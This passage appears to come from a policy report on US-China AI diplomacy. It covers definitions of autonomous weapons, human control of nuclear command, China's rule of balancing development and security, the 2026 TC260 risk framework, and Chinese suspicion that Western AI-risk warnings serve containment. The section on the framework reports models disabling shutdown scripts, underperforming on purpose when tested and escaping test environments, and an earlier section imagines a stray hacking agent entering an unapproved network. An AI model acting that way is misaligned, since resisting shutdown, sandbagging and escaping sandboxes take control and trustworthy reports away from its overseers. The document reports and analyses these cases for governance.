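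The comparison still shows where a treaty could go wrong. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Chinese glossary follows a government paper that calls autonomous weapons "unacceptable" only if they have at least these five features: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that picks and kills its own targets but can be called back by its operator would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but China could ban every "unacceptable" weapon and still keep it.

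The teams could not agree on the difference between "autonomy" and "intelligence". The American entry on intelligent weapons defines an unmanned system's intelligence as its capability to act autonomously, so the two words mean nearly the same thing. The Chinese entry describes an intelligent weapon as one whose AI, sensors and automation give it some autonomous ability, and adds that people should still be able to intervene. On that view, a weapon can be highly intelligent and still be under human control. The Chinese military's declared goal is "intelligentization" (智能化), so a rule against intelligent weapons would threaten its whole programme, while a rule against autonomous weapons might leave it largely unaffected.

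The teams turned to risk in Munich in February 2025, where they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025). The American definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" includes a crisis in which governments cannot tell which of their own actions will escalate it, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate. Without a channel, both governments in the hypothetical case are in that position by hour 7.

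Members of both delegations have also published papers together, in which each author signs their own part. In the 2025 paper, Sisson considers how to decide which dangers to tackle first. The usual method would be to multiply the probability of a crisis by its seriousness, but nobody can estimate the probability. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or begin with the technologies closest to use. Sun prefers a mixed approach that deals with mature technologies first and monitors newer ones. He also wants armies to record cases where a system's decision differs sharply from what they expected, such as when a drone misidentifies its target.

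In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a paper of American and Chinese proposals by Sisson and Jiang. According to AsiaOne, Sisson thinks only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy.

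Neither rule would necessarily have stopped the stray agent. A person had authorised it to pursue hackers, and it had not identified the network it entered as an electricity company's. To prevent the blackout, a rule would have to require an agent to stop and ask whenever it entered a network its operators had not approved.

### Building on the 2024 understanding

Xi and Biden met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The understanding does not cover AI systems that detect missiles, assess an attack or recommend a response, although any of these could mislead the person making the decision. It also does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance.

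The understanding also did not require the United States to change anything. In 2022 Washington had already said that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which covers more than the decision itself. The understanding was new because China had joined in and the two presidents had stated it together.

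In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes bringing in the other nuclear powers as one of two ways to build on this promise. Britain and France would be easy to persuade because they made a similar promise with the United States in 2022, so the main challenge is Russia. Jiang also wants China to approach Pakistan and the United States to approach India, because he thinks nuclear-armed states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may run a greater risk of losing control.

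Sun's other extension is to set detailed operating limits. He would break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the risks in each. One step might be detecting a launch, and another judging whether the signal is real. Governments could then agree, for example, that AI may help filter radar data but may never be the only source of a warning. Sun does not propose particular limits. He thinks the two sides first have to find red lines that both can accept. He also suggests that Track II talks consider whether the principle should cover other powerful strategic weapons.

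He calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic", and thinks the two countries should also consider its possible benefits. Jiang says these include faster reactions, a clearer picture of events and systems that withstand damage better. An early-warning system that ruled out a false alarm sooner would give a president more time to think. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, so a ban would require them to undo work already under way.

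In the 2025 paper, Sun distinguishes three levels of human control: systems that need a person's approval, systems that a person supervises and can interrupt, and systems that run on their own. He would require one of the first two for nuclear command and for choosing human targets, and allow full automation in some logistics and surveillance. The 2024 understanding would not prevent another problem he warns about, which is that people who are supposedly in control often do little more than approve what the machine suggests.

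Jiang would have both countries promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command, including by corrupting their data. He would have them keep nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles, starting in flashpoints such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea and eventually under a broader treaty. He also wants the two countries to cooperate on popular culture about AI and nuclear war, because China has few films on the subject.

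He adds an argument that favours Chinese doctrine. Some Chinese experts think that a promise never to use nuclear weapons first eases the time pressure that makes AI dangerous, because a country that will fire only after an attack does not have to decide within minutes of a warning. China has made this promise since 1964, and the United States has never made one. The argument holds only while China is confident that enough of its missiles would survive an attack, and its analysts fear that AI will weaken that confidence. The Pentagon has also reported for several years that China is moving towards launching on warning, before enemy missiles land.

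The Shenzhen understanding, which rests on Bessent's account, may go beyond nuclear weapons. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own. Taken literally, "any" would include the decision to shoot down an incoming missile, which existing defences can make automatically. The statement about major operations would still let AI authorise smaller ones, like the one that went wrong in the hypothetical case.

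### Objections

The most common objection is that nobody could check whether either side was keeping its promises. Kahl writes in the 2025 paper that the same AI software may run on military and civilian networks, and that nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone uses AI. Jiang concedes that his measures "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances.

One reply is that the measures are voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce accidental escalation, not arms control. Erica Lonergan calls them confidence-building measures in an article in War on the Rocks. A hotline notice is useful if its recipient can check it on arrival, even if nobody can inspect the sender's laboratories. Promises that serve a leader's own interest also need less checking. No president wants a machine to launch missiles without permission, so both governments have good reason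 to honour the 2024 understanding.

That reply works best for promises that would change little. Jiang's pledge not to attack AI in nuclear command would change much more, but a government could break it secretly and might gain a great deal by doing so in a war. In peacetime, breaking it would mostly frighten the other side, so both governments have some reason to keep it until a war, when it matters most.

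Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) sees more promise in cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons together than in either field separately. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026, and that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without agreement. Rules on human control might be easier to agree on because they do not require countries to give up warheads.

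Military secrecy is harder to get around, because a country that reveals more to reassure its rival may also expose its weaknesses. Kahl suggests that the two sides exchange their principles for testing military AI and documents about the process, but not the code, and that they announce exercises that use AI. Sun is more cautious and thinks that on military questions both sides should deepen the principles they already share before trying detailed talks or technical cooperation. The operating limits he proposes would have to wait, since setting a limit on a step requires knowing roughly how the other side carries it out. Jiang admits that academics know little about how far armed forces already use AI, so even the experts in Track II talks are partly guessing.

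Secrecy would matter most at hour 3 of the hypothetical case, because Beijing would learn from an honest notice how the American agent got in. Some commanders would rather risk a misunderstanding than lose that access. A promise made beforehand helps only if leaders have already decided that avoiding escalation is worth losing the access.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use a hotline. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military line. AsiaOne quotes her as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". On the American side, it may be unclear who should send a notice, because responsibility for AI is spread among the White House, the State Department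 and the Pentagon, while China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department.

Jiang's dedicated hotline would not cure Chinese officials' reluctance to talk in a crisis, which Freeman describes. A standard notice might help more, because its recipient can read it without replying or needing authority to speak. It could warn Beijing about a stray American agent even if every Chinese official refused to speak. But if the agent were Chinese, an officer in Beijing would have to admit a fault to the Americans within minutes, when the system Freeman describes would be slowest. Xi could solve this by approving the form in advance and letting a duty officer send it without asking, but Freeman's account of how Chinese officials behave in a crisis gives little reason to expect that he would.

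## How does the rule of balancing development and security make room for safety advocacy?

A Chinese scholar who wants officials to discuss loss of control or crisis hotlines with the Americans first has to convince them that the subject will not get in the way of economic growth. The Party's rule of "balancing development and security" (统筹发展和安全, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*) helps, because it requires officials to pursue growth and protection from risk together. Since *anquan* means both safety and security, a scholar can present a warning about AI as a loyal application of the rule.

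### Where the rule comes from

In 1992 Deng Xiaoping called development the "hard truth" (硬道理), and for the next two decades officials could justify most policies by the growth they would bring. Xi Jinping added security as a second test. In April 2014 he told the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs, that development is the foundation of security and security is a condition of development. He also introduced there his "overall national security concept" (总体国家安全观), which covered eleven kinds of security, including political, military, ecological, and scientific and technological. This allowed officials to treat a problem in almost any field as a matter of national security.

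Xi's report to the Party congress of October 2017 made balancing development and security a major principle of government. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 was the first to include the rule in its guiding ideology, and it devoted a part to the subject. The Party's proposals for the current plan, which runs to 2030, list the rule among six principles for planners.

Regulators and diplomats applied the rule to AI policy. China's binding measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, commit the state to giving development and security "equal weight" (并重, *bingzhong*), and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used the same phrase three months later. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development had to be weighed against the security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025).

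The two wordings of the rule differ slightly. *Tongchou* means planning development and security as a whole, which leaves a planner free to put most of the money into one of them, while *bingzhong* means that neither should come second. Neither wording settles what an official should do when a safety measure would reduce growth.

### One word for several dangers

Xi's speech to the same conference on 17 July 2026 shows how broadly *anquan* (安全) can be used. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), the second of his four points asks for AI that is *anquan* and controllable and always stays under human control. A sentence later, Xi objects to countries that overextend the idea of national *anquan* and put their own *anquan* above that of others, most likely meaning the United States and its export controls. An English-speaking specialist would say that the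 paragraph moves from AI safety to trade policy. Translators have not settled on one English word for *anquan* in the first sense. The official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), uses "secure and controllable", but the English title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework translates *anquan* as "safety".

The breadth of *anquan* is useful to scholars because they do not have to ask the leadership to adopt a new concern. Loss of control is already a kind of *anquan*, and the Party has said that *anquan* matters. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025) starts from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), Xi's phrase for preparing against the worst case, and uses it to warn of an AI "Chernobyl accident". His remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning, backup safeguards and more transparent algorithms. Weng is a doctoral student at the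 Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and he wrote the article under a state grant for research on national security law. A student's article is poor evidence of what the leadership thinks, but it does show that an author at the Party's own academy can compare AI to Chernobyl if he starts from an approved phrase.

The same breadth lets the state count censorship as safety work. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined standards for generative AI that regulators released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and cover 31 "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge the previous December helped to write these standards.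 The China Media Project concludes that Beijing's first priority is political control. That is a fair reading of rules for public chatbots, but Beijing may also be concerned about loss of control.

### How advocates phrase a warning

The most common approach is to present safety as a condition of lasting growth. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research body, does this in its January 2026 blue book on AI safety governance. It describes AI innovation and AI applications as a "development flywheel", in which each speeds up the other, and says the industry can achieve high-quality and sustainable development only with a "safety core" (安全内核) inside the wheel.

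Scientists make a similar case in terms of competition. At a forum in Shanghai in the autumn of 2026, He Jifeng (何积丰), an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that developers must build in trustworthiness throughout research and development and should never let AI become a "black box". Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) presented his remarks as advice on how to compete. It also quoted Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, who said that developers can no longer wait until a product is finished to find and fix its weaknesses, because some models can already carry out attacks on their own. Dong's company gains if developers agree with him.

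The argument that safety helps growth works well for faults that customers notice. A hospital will not buy software that invents diagnoses, so fixing the software helps the company sell it. The argument is weaker for the dangers that most worry Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. A model that hides its abilities from testers may be an excellent product until it causes serious harm, so a company has little commercial reason to look for the problem before then. Someone who defends safety only because it helps growth has no reply to an official who points out that growth is doing fine.

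Other speakers compare AI to a vehicle. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work, and Ambassador Xie Feng later used the phrase "check brakes before setting off". In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a horse, saying that China wanted it to run both fast and steadily, like the legendary steed that covers a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day.

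All three images reassure officials that the speaker supports AI development, but Xie's also gives a reason to hold back, which he probably didn't intend. A driver who checks the brakes and finds that they don't work shouldn't set off. Zeng argues against rushing to superintelligence because nobody has built the brakes yet, so he could use Xie's sentence unchanged. Xi's image of a horse that is already running fits Zeng's argument less well.

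The safest way for advocates to raise AI risk is to quote Xi. His second point in Shanghai begins with a call to "strengthen risk-awareness" (强化风险意识), and others soon took it up. A week later, at a forum of Asia-Pacific governments in Chengdu, Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, repeated Xi's list of safeguards, which covers laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. UDN's *APEC成都召開AI論壇 呼籲推動安全優先的人工智慧發展* (2026) reports that the governments' joint statement encouraged "*anquan*-first" (安全優先) AI development, which goes further than Beijing does at home. When Lin and Chen (2026) asked Gong Ke (龚克), who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy in Tianjin, about the thinking behind China's AI diplomacy in *From digital to embodied intelligence*, he went through all four of Xi's points.

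Premier Li Qiang provided this cover before Xi did. In June 2026 he told a business audience in Dalian that the world could not ignore growing risks of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). But a statement from the general secretary gives a nervous editor more protection than one from the premier.

In his closing warning, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. This wording also matters to anyone quoting him, because he does not suggest, there or elsewhere in the speech, that AI development should wait for safeguards to catch up.

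### What the 2026 framework names as risks

The standards committee TC260 wrote the fullest official list of AI dangers, working with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. It has issued a new version every September since 2024. The list has included loss of control from the start, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the 2024 version, the committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, noted that these concerns sat beside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

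The third version came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Trump received Xi in Washington. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters write that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape their foresight and control. They sort the risks into three groups:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology itself, such as invented answers, poisoned training data, and models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.
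- **Application risks** come from use. Examples are AI agents with too much authority, robots that injure people, and agents that start a cyberattack by themselves in pursuit of a legitimate task.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and include AI that escapes human control.

A box on unintended behaviour describes cases from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Some performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The box names no company, but this last behaviour fits what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Chinese models have the problem too. In August, according to Reuters, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute.

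Much of this would be familiar to a safety researcher in California, but some items would not. The framework lists export controls by "individual countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain, in the same group as faulty chips and models that deceive their testers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, finds threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and even limits on carbon emissions in the later parts. It warns that Beijing and Washington enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions in Geneva, and a Chinese delegate at talks on "AI *anquan*" could now cite the framework when doing the same.

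The framework is guidance, so companies can legally ignore it. But according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), a law professor in Beijing, said on state television that regulators can use it to judge companies, so a sensible company will check itself against the framework first. Binding duties come from other rules, above all the 2023 measures, which apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, who runs the newsletter Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model and never released it to the public could largely avoid the binding rules.

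That may change for agents. In May the CAC and two ministries issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and leaves final decisions to users. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a longer version of the Reuters report.

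### Where the room ends

TC260 states the limit of the rule in its first paragraph on principles, which gives development and security equal weight and then calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Read strictly, the sentence contradicts itself, but an official can take it to mean that China will build AI and that safety concerns how it does so. Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓), a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, put the same view more plainly in April 2026: "The priority remains to promote its development" (World Internet Conference, 2026). She wanted economic rationality and public acceptance to balance this priority, and said that scientists alone should not drive AI's development.

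Calls to slow or stop AI do not fit this view. When prominent figures in the American industry made such calls in September, the foreign ministry dismissed talk of threats as harmful to global governance. Chinese scientists took up the subject at the Hong Kong forum on 2 December, two days after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, published new essays.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, was the bluntest. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He thought regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, an exception the headline leaves out.

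Gao's narrowly worded exception could have a wide effect. It comes close to the red line on self-improvement that several of his senior colleagues signed in Beijing in 2024. If laboratories are now using AI to build better AI, as Xue Lan told the same forum, some of the most advanced systems may soon meet Gao's test. He would then agree to stop the systems that safety advocates fear most, while still refusing to slow the field as a whole. How much he would stop depends on who decides that a system can exceed its design, and Xue warned that even the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross its limits.

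Gong Ke also opposed a general slowdown. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

Aviation is regulated more strictly than he made it sound. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, however strong the demand. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China's regulator was the first to ground the aircraft, and nobody accused it of opposing aviation. If a Chinese regulator could do the same to a family of AI models, it would have a power that Amodei might want. The comparison also makes AI seem better understood than it is, because engineers largely understand why aircraft stay in the air but cannot yet explain most of what happens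 inside a large model.

These scholars' remarks are not government policy, although they agree with it. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢 2026), Xinhua's report on the forum, covers the hosts' speeches but leaves out the argument over slowing down. Advocates can raise the question in the state press, as Zeng and Xue have shown, but they seem unable to get it from there into a policy document.

### Does the rule help the advocates or blunt them?

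The rule helps safety advocates first by giving them access to officials. It would be risky for an official to invite a professor who warned that AI might end humanity and cited only foreign scientists. If she says that she is applying the general secretary's call for risk awareness, the official can invite her to a meeting without having to defend the choice. Advocates can also cite official documents when they tell foreign audiences that Beijing takes such risks seriously. TC260, for example, includes threats to human survival among the risks that call for timely action, and it wants work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

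The rule gives safety advocates access, but it also gives officials an easy way to put them off. *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that when journalists asked the foreign ministry about American warnings on 15 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and cited the framework that TC260 had released the day before. His reply was accurate, but he could have given the same one to a much more serious warning, or to a complaint that China regulates too much.

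Suppose a Chinese laboratory finishes a model that would make factories much more efficient, but tests suggest that it sometimes deceives its evaluators. One official could hold it back because security is a condition of development, while another could release it with extra monitoring because development is the foundation of security. Both would be following the rule, so a safety advocate could not use it to prove the second official wrong. She would need a more exact standard, such as a test score above which nobody may release a model. TC260 has made a start by sorting risks into five grades and asking for measures to match. Nobody can yet tell whether a high grade would stop a release that a ministry wanted.

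Officials can also meet the demand for *anquan* with the kind they already prefer. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk the day before the framework appeared. He worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, and then about cyberthreats. He did not mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). An increase in *anquan* spending after such an essay might pay for better censorship but no research on controlling advanced models. Tse, whose organisation wants cooperation, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised", but those priorities determine which risks get funding.

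The rule probably helps advocates who ask for measures a country can take while it keeps developing AI, such as tests before release, human approval for risky actions, and reports when something goes wrong. It does little for Zeng, whose proposal would force a choice between development and security. Talks with the United States mostly concern measures that are compatible with development. In Hong Kong, Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, and neither step would delay Chinese models. Even Gao favoured working with the Americans, because he thought cooperation would make AI advance faster.

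## How do they answer the charge that Western AI risk talk is a way to contain China?

An official who accepts that AI could escape human control may still not want to discuss it with Americans, because he suspects their motives. Many Chinese writers think Western warnings about AI serve containment, an American policy of holding back China's rise. Some think American companies exaggerate the danger to win customers and favourable laws. Others think the danger is real but that Washington uses it as an excuse to keep technology from China. Proponents of talks have to answer both groups, though they believe part of the charge themselves.

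### Why Chinese writers suspect the warnings

American restrictions on Chinese technology have grown for almost a decade, usually in the name of security. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Guancha.cn's August interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, traces them through three administrations. Trump's first government put Huawei and other companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence. Biden's government shifted its focus from single companies to the technologies that limit how capable Chinese AI can become. It restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Its officials promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies, but Cai observes that the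 restrictions kept spreading to more technologies. Trump's second government also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, which would deprive China of customers as well as supplies.

Chinese state newspapers connect warnings about China's AI with these measures. On 27 March 2025, the day after Washington added 80 companies to its export control list, the Global Times commentary *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) called the "China AI threat" an updated version of an older story. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) describes a "three-pronged containment strategy" that limits China's access to advanced chips, its ability to make them and its use of foreign cloud computing. In a November 2025 essay on military AI, Xiao Qian of CISS, who wants talks, writes more mildly that China regards American export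 controls and company listings as efforts to contain its AI development and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress.

Some of the Americans who warn about AI's dangers also work to restrict China's access to it. Tarun Chhabra led the American side at the Geneva talks of May 2024 and later joined Anthropic, the company that has warned most loudly about AI's dangers. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He faulted the Biden administration, in which he had served, for not acting decisively enough. He also said that Anthropic does not provide its models to majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should not "make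 it easier for the CCP to catch up". A Chinese diplomat who remembers Chhabra from Geneva could reasonably question the purpose of discussing shared risks there.

Chinese writers could also point to a US restriction on an American company's models. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government demanded, on national security grounds, that Anthropic suspend all foreigners' access to two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. Wang and Zhang compare the demand to Cold War tactics.

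The slowdown that some American executives now want would also favour whichever country is ahead. Suppose Chinese laboratories need six months at today's speed to reach where American laboratories are now. If both countries agreed to work at half speed, the Chinese laboratories would need a year. A ceiling on model capabilities would be fairer, because Chinese laboratories could catch up by reaching it, whereas a slowdown has no such end point. The Carnegie scholar Leia Wang told CBS News that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

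Some Americans accept the premise. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) writes that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal". That threat would do little to reassure anyone in Beijing who already suspects pressure.

The American lead might even survive a slowdown that China did not join. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis in the American newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American ones closely. Chinese laboratories learn from published research and proven methods, and some train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a practice called distillation.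 If American laboratories released fewer models, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from. The estimates are rough, but they make it harder to dismiss the Chinese suspicion that an American company could call for restraint without giving up first place.

### Amodei's essay and its Chinese readers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made it much easier to suspect that Western AI risk talk is a way to contain China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harms such as loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism can keep up. But he also urged policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on chip smuggling and prevent "unauthorized distillation", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

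Amodei thinks the requests fit together because a country with a large lead has room to slow down. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a passage in which he expected his measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. An American reader may find this prudent, but to a Chinese reader it means that China should first fall further behind and then help slow the race.

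Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial the next day. The editors saw Amodei's warning as a pretext for curbing China's AI and shutting the country out of global AI governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. They also used the danger he warned about to argue for including China, saying that its exclusion from global innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

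China Daily's writers made the same complaint with more humour, comparing the proposed coordination among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Yet they supported the planned dialogue between the two governments and wanted cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

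The government's own reply was shorter and milder. On Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, when asked about the essay, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said this served nobody's interest and that all parties should work together. CBS News translated "fearmongering" as "narratives of threat", which sounds less like an accusation of bad faith. Guo objected to confrontation but did not dispute that AI is dangerous, and the next day he referred reporters to China's own new framework of AI risks.

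Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the containment charge in an essay on AI risk published that Sunday, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. KPBS reports that he also said American models, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI, can find large numbers of software flaws and carry out complex hacking, which he saw as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

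Chen's alarm does not fit well with the theory that American companies invent the danger. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies gain by making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure, competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and valuations rise. Liu may be right about the incentive, and Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market debut at the time. But if its models were mostly hype, they would pose little threat to China's power grid. Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

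Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on technology policy, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The two aims conflict, but the United States pursued both with the Soviet Union, negotiating limits on nuclear weapons while it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But its negotiators did not present the trade restrictions as part of arms control, whereas Amodei put chip controls and restraint into a single plan.

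Some of the angriest responses came from people who take advanced AI very seriously. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. He writes kernels, small programs that make calculations run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match him within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him. But he wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Chinese technologists mostly applauded the post. Liu accepts that there is an arms race and that it is cruel, so he hardly needs convincing that AI could do harm, but he distrusts the people who propose to stop it.

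Irene Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing misread Amodei because they look for his motives in balance sheets and opinion polls. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei wants export controls because he prefers democracy and expects AI to decide national power. The acquaintance thought there had to be more to it. If Zhang is right, Amodei is sincere, and the charge that he is only selling a product is wrong. But the charge of containment becomes more serious, because someone who sincerely believes democracies should lead will still want China to be behind after his company has gone public.

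The charge is weakest when it depends on there being a single American plan. Trump, who decides on chip controls, called the pressure for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. He has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing has avoided to develop its own industry. By mid-September his government had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation, partly because China can cut off the rare earths that American factories need. Washington would restrict chips even if nobody there had ever worried about loss of control, since it justified the 2022 controls mainly on the grounds that advanced chips help the Chinese military. Refusing to discuss AI risk is therefore unlikely to free China from any of these restrictions.

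### Fu Ying in Paris and Munich

Fu Ying addressed the dispute over motives in person before Amodei's essay made it worse. In February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris, she shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the first International AI Safety Report. In an exchange the BBC described as barbed, Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document, whose Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and admitted that she had not finished it. She said China had called its new body a network for AI development and safety to emphasise collaboration. She also regretted that relations between China and the United States were worsening as the science advanced, because this made it harder to manage the risks together.

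Fu then defended open-source models. She argued that people have a better chance of finding and fixing a system's faults when they can see how it works, and that the secrecy of the large American companies made people nervous. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open models too, but granted that outsiders could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek's model than in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

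Their disagreement bears on the containment charge because a rule against releasing powerful open models would fall mainly on China, even if its only purpose were safety. Leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Fu presented openness as a safety policy in itself, which let her oppose such a rule without denying the risk. She did not accuse Bengio of wanting the rule to fall mainly on China.

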